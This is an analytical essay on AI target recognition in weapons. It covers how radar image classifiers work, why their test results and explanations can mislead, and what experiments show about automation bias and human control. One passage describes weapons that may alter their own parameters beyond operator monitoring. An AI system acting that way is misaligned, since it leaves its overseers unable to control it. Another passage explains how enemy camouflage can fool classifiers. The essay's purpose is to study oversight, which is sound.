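Much military research on target recognition uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the task into detection, which finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification, which assigns each of them to a category such as "oil tanker". A typical classifier works as follows:

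1. The sensor records the scene as a grid of numbers. An image 128 pixels wide and 128 high has 16,384 of them, each giving the strength of the echo from one spot.
2. The network's first layer multiplies small patches of the grid by numbers called weights, adds up the results and sets negative sums to zero. The output is a new grid with high values wherever the image contains some simple pattern, such as an edge.
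3. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it, until a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers summarises the object.
4. The last layer turns this list into one score for each category and rescales the scores so that they add up to 100%.
5. The software compares the highest score with a threshold. In a decision-support system, an object above the threshold goes on a list for a person to consider. In an autonomous weapon, it can lead directly to a strike.

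Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". The usual rescaling formula turns them into about 84%, 11% and 4%, so with a threshold of 80% the object counts as a tank. Developers have to check separately how closely these percentages match the actual chances of being right, which may differ. The percentages also add up to 100% across the categories the developers included, so if a tractor appears and "tractor" is not a category, the software still has to divide the whole 100% among tank, truck and bus.

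Developers set the weights by training the network on labelled images. A procedure calculates the error in the network's scores and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and this is repeated many times. Nobody programs in a definition of a gun barrel. ResNet18, a small network that researchers often use, has about 11 million weights, and the effect of each depends on the others, so one can't find a weight that stands for "has a gun barrel". *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) illustrates how a network might represent a cat as a list of numbers beginning −0.2, 0.3, −4.2, 5.1, and a dog as a list beginning −0.2, 0.4, −4.0, 5.1. The lists are similar because cats and dogs have a lot in common, but none of the numbers is labelled with a shared feature.

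The Ukrainian investigators who read the memory of Russian drones could learn what the developers wanted the software to attack. Even with a complete copy of a network's weights, they would have had to run the network on pictures of water tanks to find out whether it would also classify a white water tank as a propane tank.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

People can fail to understand a targeting system because someone is withholding information, because they lack the training to use the information they have, or because the model is too complex for anyone to follow. These obstacles have different remedies.

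Much of *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for a Canadian think tank, is about secrecy. Armed forces classify the details of their systems. Israel, for example, has disclosed little about how the targeting software it used in Gaza works. Secrecy has a military purpose, since an enemy who knows how a system works may be able to corrupt its data or interfere with it. A government can inform its own operators while telling outsiders nothing. Marijan finds armed forces much more willing to accept this "internal transparency" than to let outsiders evaluate their systems.

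Some opacity comes from the user's lack of training. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, take this point from Jenna Burrell, who called it "technical illiteracy". A system may be perfectly clear to its developer but opaque to a commander who has never learned what a confidence score means. Training can fix this if the instructors understand the system themselves.

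Even experts with full access to a system still face its complexity. Nobody can trace millions of interacting weights by hand, and developers may retrain a system every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Wood and Rebera call this opacity "in practice". They add that some systems are opaque "in principle", because no human could identify what their layers mean or because the software rewrites itself during operation. They think nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Opacity in principle is hard to establish, since a failure so far to find meaning in a network's layers does not prove there is none. Whether a system is opaque in principle or only in practice makes little difference to a commander who has to use the weapon next week.

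Linking several systems together makes the problem worse. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether anyone could explain the combined output of many AI systems, even if each could be explained on its own. He leaves the question open.

### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between predictability and understandability in military AI. A predictable system does what its users expect, and an understandable one does so for reasons they can follow. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) measures predictability by how well people can anticipate a system's behaviour, including its mistakes. For example, if a classifier always mistakes one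 model of bus for a troop carrier, a commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from bus routes.

People can understand a system without being able to predict what it will do, and the reverse is also true. The user of a radar-hunting Harpy understands its rule but cannot predict which radar it will strike. A neural network that has identified ships correctly for years in one strait is predictable there, even if nobody can explain how it does so. Still, understanding often helps with prediction. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, Article 36 treats opacity as a barrier to predicting outcomes as well as to answering for them. In the group's podcast *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) likewise argue that users must understand the system they use. Their case is strongest in new conditions, where the system's record is a poor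 guide.

People who lack a technical understanding of a classifier may try to predict its mistakes by asking whether they would make the same ones. Recent experiments suggest this is unreliable. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares how people and AI models answer questions about images. Gemini-3.8-Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that people got wrong. The 2,876 questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026) were all meant to be easy for people, but current models still had consistent weaknesses on them.

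Predicting which weaknesses more computation will remove is equally hard. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found that letting models take several steps on visual tasks, in an "agent loop", reduced cases of misidentified objects, people or roles from 181 to 147. Cases in which a model mistook an overlap in a flat picture for real alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101. These were general-purpose models, and a specialised targeting system will have different faults. Those faults may also differ from a soldier's, so soldiers' sense of what is easy to recognise may mislead them about what the system will get right.

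### What test results can establish

Suppose testers run a targeting system 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate just below that. The 95% upper limit after *n* trials without failure is about 3/*n*.

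If a targeting system completes 300 independent trials without failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is no more than about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a system that sorts photographs, but if an armed force used a weapon with that rate 200 times, the chance of at least one failure would be about 87%. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without failure to lower the limit to 0.1%, and a single failure in the original 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Flying past the same tank in the same field 300 times does not count as 300 independent trials. Retraining the network also produces a different classifier, for which the old results are only indirect evidence.

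The share of a system's flags that are correct also depends on what proportion of the objects in an area are military. Suppose an area contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. A system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990, which is about 20. It therefore flags about 29 objects, of which 9, or 31%, are military. If an autonomous weapon attacked every flagged object, more than two thirds of its strikes would hit civilian objects.

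The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate, because it classifies about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly. By the same measure, a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. In a formation where 500 of the 1,000 objects are military, the same system, with the same error rates, would flag about 450 of them and only 10 civilian objects, so 98% of its flags would be right. A commander therefore needs an estimate of how common military objects are in the area, which no test of the weapon can supply.

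*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) accordingly calls for a high detection probability, an adequate rate of false alarms, and warnings to users when the system's confidence is low. Raising the threshold for a flag usually reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more targets. In the example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% without missing any more targets would leave about two wrong flags alongside the nine right ones. Low-confidence warnings help less with unfamiliar objects, because the system may classify a tractor as a tank with high confidence.

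### When the battlefield differs from the test

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the place where the weapon will operate. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology measured what can happen when they don't. They assembled 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone in five kinds of surroundings, and tested how well ten neural networks identified the type of vehicle. SARATR-X, a network made by some of the same researchers, did best when the test images resembled the training images. The table compares its accuracy with the best result any of the ten achieved.

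| What differed between training and test | SARATR-X | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Steeper viewing angle | 39.9% | 43.1% |
| Side from which the radar viewed the vehicle | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Open ground in training; city, factory and woodland in the test | 19.5% | 33.6% |
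| The woodland part of that test | 2.7% | 27.6% |

In woodland, SARATR-X was barely better than random guessing, which would be right 2.5% of the time among 40 types. Trees produced strong echoes that confused the image of the vehicle. A new frequency band reduced accuracy much less, which would have been hard to predict without running the test. HDANet did best in woodland but scored only 89.1% on the easy test, so a defence ministry that used that test to choose between it and SARATR-X would have bought the network that does worse in woodland.

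These figures do not predict the failure rate of any actual weapon. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the training narrow, and a sensible developer would include woodland and more viewing angles. They also counted confusing two makes of small car as an error, whereas an attacker mainly needs to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. But developers cannot include everything, and a high score is weak evidence of how a system will perform in conditions they left out. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) similarly warns, about military AI in general, that poor, scarce or biased data may lead to unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law.

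A test can make a system look better than it is, as the American dataset MSTAR shows. It contains radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s, and more than half of the studies in this field still use it. Neural networks now score nearly 99% on its standard test. Liu and colleagues point out that most of its public images come from one location, and that features of the background are correlated with particular vehicles. A network can therefore score well partly by recognising the ground. Boothby worries that a system may give right answers for the wrong reasons in tests, then apply the same logic in combat with disastrous results. He wants testers to reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will receive, as well as the task it will perform.

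### Decoys and learning during use

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that testers cannot try every condition, and that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output. Such input changes mostly arise by accident in civilian use, but in war an enemy looks for them. Suppose 1% of possible camouflage patterns would make a classifier mistake a tank for a truck. Testers who tried patterns at random would measure a failure rate of 1%, but an enemy who discovered one of those patterns could paint it on every tank.

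Decoys such as inflatable tanks mainly waste ammunition unless they stand near civilians. Disguise can create a less obvious danger to civilians, even when it doesn't fool the software. If soldiers start driving vehicles that resemble civilian trucks, developers may lower the system's threshold for flagging a target in order to catch them. If that raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 4%, the system in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 40 civilian objects instead of 20.

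One response is to let the weapon keep learning while it operates. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that such systems may alter their own parameters in ways operators cannot monitor or control. The test results would then describe the weapon only as it was before launch. Wood and Rebera add that investigators might be unable to determine afterwards what code it had been running. Developers can avoid this by fixing the weights before deployment, but a fixed classifier cannot adapt to a new decoy until someone retrains and retests it. If the enemy changes camouflage every few weeks, there may not be time to run 3,000 trials between changes.

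### What explanation methods deliver, and where they mislead

Explainable AI is the attempt to recover reasons from a system that was not built to provide them. Most methods use a second program to analyse the system's inputs and outputs, or its internal calculations.

The most familiar kind of explanation for images is a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the score. Some methods calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others cover part of the image and run the classifier again. A developer who saw that the map highlighted the grass around a tank would have reason to suspect the training data. But researchers have no known correct map to compare it with. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that they can label where a target is in a picture, but not what evidence a model relied on. A map may highlight the tank even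 though the classifier was using something nearby, and a map that highlights the grass may be more accurate.

Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, recounts some discouraging results. Some methods produced maps that were insensitive to changes in the model's parameters, which makes it doubtful that the maps show how the model works. When researchers removed the features that various methods ranked highest and retrained the model, several methods did about as well as random rankings. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice could also alter the map. One common check deletes the highlighted pixels in order and records how fast the model's score falls, but the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

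Feature attribution divides the score between parts of the input. SHAP, a popular version, averages how much each feature adds when it joins every possible combination of the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "tank" 10 points when it detects neither a hot engine nor a barrel shape, 40 with only the engine, 30 with only the barrel, and 90 with both. The engine adds 30 points alone and 60 when the barrel is already there, so its share is the average, 45. The barrel's share is 35. The shares add up to the increase from 10 to 90, but they don't show that neither feature would have produced a high score without the other.

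The calculation also requires a choice of what to put in the barrel's place when it is removed from the image, and grey, grass or sky may give different shares. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to such unstated choices. It also describes saturation, in which a method that relies on small changes misses an important feature because the score is already so high that small changes no longer affect it. Exact SHAP values take so long to compute that programs usually estimate them, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) points out that two runs with different random numbers may identify different features as important. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) summarises an earlier, more basic theoretical result that, under very general assumptions, a large positive share does not prove that a feature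 mattered to the prediction.

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the outputs of the complex one. People can read the tree, but Marijan stresses that it only approximates the original, and she cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding". If a tree matched a classifier in 95% of cases, the mismatches might well be concentrated among the unusual objects whose classification an operator most needed explained.

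Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the output. For instance, the software would have classified the vehicle as a bus if the vehicle had been a metre longer. This comes closer to what an operator wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and finds that existing tests of heat maps mostly neglect the second. An operator would similarly ask why the software chose "troop carrier" and not "bus". However, many counterfactuals may be true of the same output, and Martens and colleagues warn that whoever supplies them can pick the convenient ones. Counterfactuals can also reveal a system's thresholds, which could help an enemy design a disguise.

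Even a perfect explanation of why software flagged a truck would not establish that the truck is a lawful target. Martens and colleagues draw a similar distinction between asking why a system denied someone credit and asking why that person is not creditworthy. Nobody would read an autonomous weapon's explanation before the strike, although a recorded one might help investigators later. Explanations are probably most useful to developers, who have time to try several methods and to check a suspicion by running new tests. Experiments have addressed whether explanations also improve the decisions of people who use targeting advice.

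### Does control require an explanation?

Devitt, then at an Australian research centre for autonomous systems, defends relying on systems that nobody can fully explain. She starts from reliabilism, the theory that someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it, and the belief comes from a reliable process. On this view, people can test and trust an opaque weapon without knowing how it reaches a particular decision, just as they can learn the temperature from a thermometer without knowing how it works.

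Devitt does not think a good record is enough for every decision. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, she distinguishes "animal knowledge", which is accurate because of skill but involves no reflection, from "reflective knowledge", which includes an understanding of how the belief came about. A fighter pilot who evades detection by instinct has animal knowledge. Devitt would let an autonomous drone navigate on probabilities, but she would require reflective knowledge and appropriate human input before it used lethal force. She also says that people in control of such weapons should have knowledge that is "safe, not lucky" and open to scrutiny.

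Devitt's main example of a reliable weapon is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships. Its software checks whether an approaching object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed lies between set limits. Devitt argues that the Phalanx is safe because only offensive weapons could meet these criteria. Her argument relies on understanding the rule, which anyone can read, so it does little to show that a good test record would be enough for a neural network.

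The thermometer is a better example, but a weapon operates in more varied surroundings, where an enemy may use deception. Devitt herself describes a soldier in a tank whose normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has secretly replaced the feed with a false one, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. The soldier's belief is true and the feed has an excellent record, yet she is right only by luck. A tested process can be relied on only if it is still the one in use.

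The philosopher Sullivan (2022) makes a more persuasive case for reliability. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent, does more than opacity to prevent people from understanding the world through the model. Applied to weapons, her argument would favour a classifier that recognises warships from well-studied radar echoes over one that infers hostile intent from how a person walks. Both may be equally opaque, but there is much better evidence that the echo pattern indicates a warship than that the walk indicates hostility.

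The opposing argument is that people need to know a system's reasons to tell when its track record no longer applies. A commander who learns that a classifier relies partly on open ground around a vehicle can avoid using the classifier in woodland before anyone has tested it there. Boothby adds that when people make mistakes, others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, whereas with AI this may be impossible or take too long. But existing explanation methods cannot meet this standard, and armed forces do not apply it consistently to people. A soldier's account of why he fired may also be incomplete or mistaken. Boothby expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with higher thresholds for uses where failure would be worse.

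Wood and Rebera think part of the answer lies in the user's character. They think commanders can learn to use an opaque system well by becoming familiar with how it behaves, as an animal handler does with an animal. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also proposes a "humans-as-handlers" approach, and observes that "explainable" models can be just as opaque in practice as others. By default, though, Wood and Rebera would not deploy an opaque system. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and think commanders should consider such a system only when they expect to run out of judgement without it. Even then, commanders should first look for a more transparent system or a subordinate who can take over the task. Anyone who lacks a minimal understanding of how the system works and what mistakes it might make should not deploy it, and superiors should withhold it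 from people who cannot judge their own limits.

The comparison with animal handlers has some merit, because people do learn when to rely on a dog whose reasoning they cannot inspect. They learn this by seeing, thousands of times, what the dog does and whether it was right. The user of a loitering munition may launch only a few, may never find out what they hit, and may receive a retrained version the following month. A handler's instincts from open training grounds would also have been little help with SARATR-X in woodland. The rule about when to deploy has a further weakness, because commanders must assess their own judgement just as it reaches its limits. Wood and Rebera would answer that they intend judgement to work alongside testing and institutional rules, and that it is needed to apply those rules. This is reasonable, but users who have had no chance to become familiar with the weapon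 must then rely mostly on test results.

The dispute has practical consequences because negotiators in Geneva have removed explainability from their draft text. A commander needs to know the conditions in which the measured reliability holds and whether those conditions exist at the target, but does not need an explanation of every output, which nobody demands of a radar or a rifle sight. Extensive testing can provide this knowledge where the environment is simple and the target is distinctive, as with a missile approaching a ship. As the surroundings become more varied and the enemy more inventive, tests cover a smaller share of what the classifier may encounter, so the commander needs to know more about what it depends on.

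Weapons that would identify fighters by their behaviour are the hardest case for both testing and explanation. Testers would need many examples of people preparing to attack, surrendering or running for shelter, with reliable labels for what each person was doing. They would also need to know how these movements differ from place to place. Without such data, operators have no well-established failure rate to rely on, and a heat map highlighting a person's raised arm would not show them what the gesture meant.

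## How well do people judge a machine's targeting advice?

Governments often present human review of a decision-support system's advice as the safeguard against faulty software. In the earlier example, only 9 of the 29 objects the software flagged were military. An ideal reviewer would approve those 9 and reject the other 20, but real reviewers sometimes approve objects that aren't military or reject ones that are.

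### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation bias causes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier. It also causes errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, such as a bus beside the target that the software did not mark.

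One reason people misjudge a machine's advice is that checking it takes effort. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz draws on a distinction between deliberative reasoning, which people use for weighty decisions, and automatic reasoning, which they use for routine ones. Automatic reasoning is fast, but it leads people to suppress doubt, fit fragments of information into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. She thinks people are more likely to reason this way when a system is fast and highly automated.

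Reliable machines also make people complacent. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct outputs has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. More reliable software may therefore leave its users worse at catching the mistakes it still makes.

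People who rely on a machine may also lose skill and situational awareness. An operator who stops working out what is happening on the ground has nothing to compare the software's output with. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from a biased AI system. They kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the bias to ambiguous images.

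Time pressure makes a machine's advice harder to judge. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot who supervises drones and receives a list of targets in the middle of combat. In the rush, the pilot might overlook that one of them is a civilian aircraft. A large number of recommendations can also create time pressure. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds a hundred targets in a year with an AI system that generates fifty a day. That is about 180 times as many, which leaves far less time for each target unless the armed force adds reviewers.

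The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. This can also kill civilians if the rejected advice is that an object is not a target. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by its combat system.

### Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets

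*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent experimental study of military personnel, found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

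These results count against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to software more than to a colleague. However, a preference for one source over another does not show how often people notice a wrong recommendation. A soldier could be warier of software than of an intelligence officer and still approve most of the software's mistakes.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested for mistakes directly by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively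 tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had done the same task in 2022.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
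| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. They were also much better at the task, in which guessing would be right half the time. The difference in the third row remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

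The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If that answer was right, they had no reason to change it, but the analysis would count them as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

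Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in the Australian study *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked participants whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. For some decisions, participants had "vision AI", software that labels objects on a screen as people, vehicles or buildings. The labels made no significant difference to decisions in fairly simple situations, where participants were confident in what they saw for themselves. The researchers conclude that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature, and that some of the hope that it will improve soldiers' decisions may be unfounded. The result does not show whether the labels affect decisions when people cannot rely on what they see for themselves.

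### Earlier experiments

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who were unsure of what they had seen. They showed 135 participants eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

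When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the others, they must have reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to protect against bad advice. People who are unsure of their memory can reasonably consult a partner they believe is competent, but the robot's advice was worthless and participants had no way to find out. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets.

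Horowitz and Kahn had earlier given the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the civilians they later compared with the cadets (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

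These percentages include switches to correct advice as well as to wrong advice, so they do not measure bias by themselves. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average (53%), barely better than guessing. People who perform that poorly may be wise to defer to an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes another experiment, in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Without advice, almost nobody chose person C. When researchers said that an AI system had identified C as the terrorist, 35% did. Everyone who chose C said they had trusted the AI, and one explained that "artificial intelligence does not lie".

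Much of the early research concerned aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people performing a simulated flying task with and without an automated aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2004 the engineer Missy Cummings applied this research to time-critical military decisions. According to Schwarz, she argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution. This tendency is dangerous when the decision is whether to kill, though it may do little harm in routine work.

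### How far volunteers stand in for trained operators

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel in their experiment, because relatively junior personnel do this sort of work and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Results from West Point, which both researchers helped to produce, suggest that there is reason to expect a difference.

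Research outside the military has produced similar findings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. These workers had no knowledge of the questions they were answering, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had an incentive to finish quickly. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, researchers found much weaker evidence of bias or none.

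Experiments with volunteers therefore probably exaggerate how carelessly a trained operator would accept advice, but they may underestimate complacency. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on the whole survey, whereas an operator may use the same system for months, see it succeed repeatedly, and have superiors who expect quick approvals. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was right only by chance, while armed forces would presumably field systems that are usually right. The aircraft task could not detect errors of omission, since participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

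Soldiers are also a varied group. Cadets are still students, and Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with experienced officers, non-commissioned officers and other branches of the armed forces. The Israeli experiments come closer to actual targeting because they used a replica of a real system and many military personnel, although no participant's approval led to a real strike.

### Training, explanations, delay and second reviewers

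Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadet study suggests training could reduce automation bias among military users of AI. This is plausible, but the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point also selects its students, and the two groups took the survey three years apart. A short course might even be counterproductive if it takes people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little, because Horowitz and Kahn found the most switching among people with a little knowledge. Training also cannot help much if personnel are under standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a danger that Kahn and colleagues attribute to commanders and not to the bias of individual operators.

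Information about how well a system has been tested influences trained people. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. Matched civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response would be sensible with a real system, but the advice in this experiment was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the reassuring one led them to trust bad advice more. A displayed confidence score carries the same risk if nobody has checked it against results.

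Explanations have had mixed results. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced participants' aversion to the software and, according to the abstract, encouraged them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Greater willingness to follow advice helps only when the advice is good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs prompt people to examine an output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. An operator would probably learn more from the date and source of the photograph behind a recommendation than from a heat map, because the operator can check them.

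There is less evidence about enforced delays, which none of these experiments tested. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they liked before giving their first answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. More time helped them little because the image no longer contained the information they needed. A delay seems more promising where the operator can use it to request another sensor image or call someone near the target.

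None of these experiments tested a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 20% of wrong flags and their errors are independent, two of them will catch 36%. They will catch fewer if both look at the same misleading image, or if the second is less careful after learning that the first has approved. The second reviewer may relax in this way, since the cadets switched about as often on the advice of a supposed human analyst (6.1%) as on that of an algorithm (6.5%). A second reviewer would be most useful with separate information and no knowledge of the first reviewer's verdict.

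### Measuring how much a person contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. Their measure uses entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If a decision has possible outcomes with probabilities *p*, its entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A decision that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and one whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. They define the human share of responsibility for an action *Z* as

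Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements, *Y*ₐ is its analysis of them and *Y*ₛ is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action taken once all of these are known. In the model, only the person can account for that remaining uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action taken, and 1 if the action is independent of it.

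Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and lets a person decide whether to attack each one. Here the ratio simplifies to *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *X* is the person's decision and *Y* is the machine's classification. In their model, 20% of the objects are targets. The person and the machine observe different properties of each object, such as its appearance and its radar echo, and have different "sensitivities", or abilities to tell targets from non-targets. The person is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and combines its classification with his or her own observations. Both weight the difference between a right and a wrong decision two thirds as heavily for a non-target as for a target.

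Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the person a sensitivity of 1, on the scale that Douer and Meyer use. Their formulas then give these results:

1. The machine flags about 19% of the objects, and 72% of its flags are correct.
2. The person attacks 92% of the flagged objects and fewer than 1% of the others.
3. The entropy of the person's decision is about 0.69 bits, but only 0.135 bits remain once the machine's classification is known.
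4. The person's share of responsibility is 0.135 / 0.69, or about 20%.

This person can veto every attack but approves about 80% of the machine's wrong flags, because the machine is usually right and its flag outweighs the person's own weaker evidence. The model excludes laziness and bias, so neither explains these approvals. An operator who approved every flag and attacked nothing else would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the machine's output could predict every decision.

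The human share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and approaches zero when the machine is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, the share is between 40% and 80%, depending on how sensitive they are. With a machine three times as sensitive, the share rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% if the person's threshold of evidence for attacking is much higher or lower than the machine's. A person far more concerned about killing civilians than the designers were would therefore contribute more.

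The model can expose a nominal veto, but a high score does not mean good control. Someone who ignored the machine and tossed a coin over each object would score 100%. A person who was always right would score zero if the machine was also always right, however carefully the person checked. The score also depends on which objects the calculation includes. If it includes only flagged objects, the machine's output never varies, so the simplified formula would give a score of 100% to a person who approved 98% of them.

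Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The model assumes that both parties' abilities and working conditions stay the same. It leaves out how long decisions take, so it can give the same score to a person in the loop and a person on the loop. It also describes an average over many decisions, so an investigator cannot use it to determine how much someone contributed to one strike.

In the experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people's sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had contributed. Asking operators how responsible they feel would therefore not reliably show how much they contributed to a decision.

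### Do these systems shape the judgement that is meant to control them?

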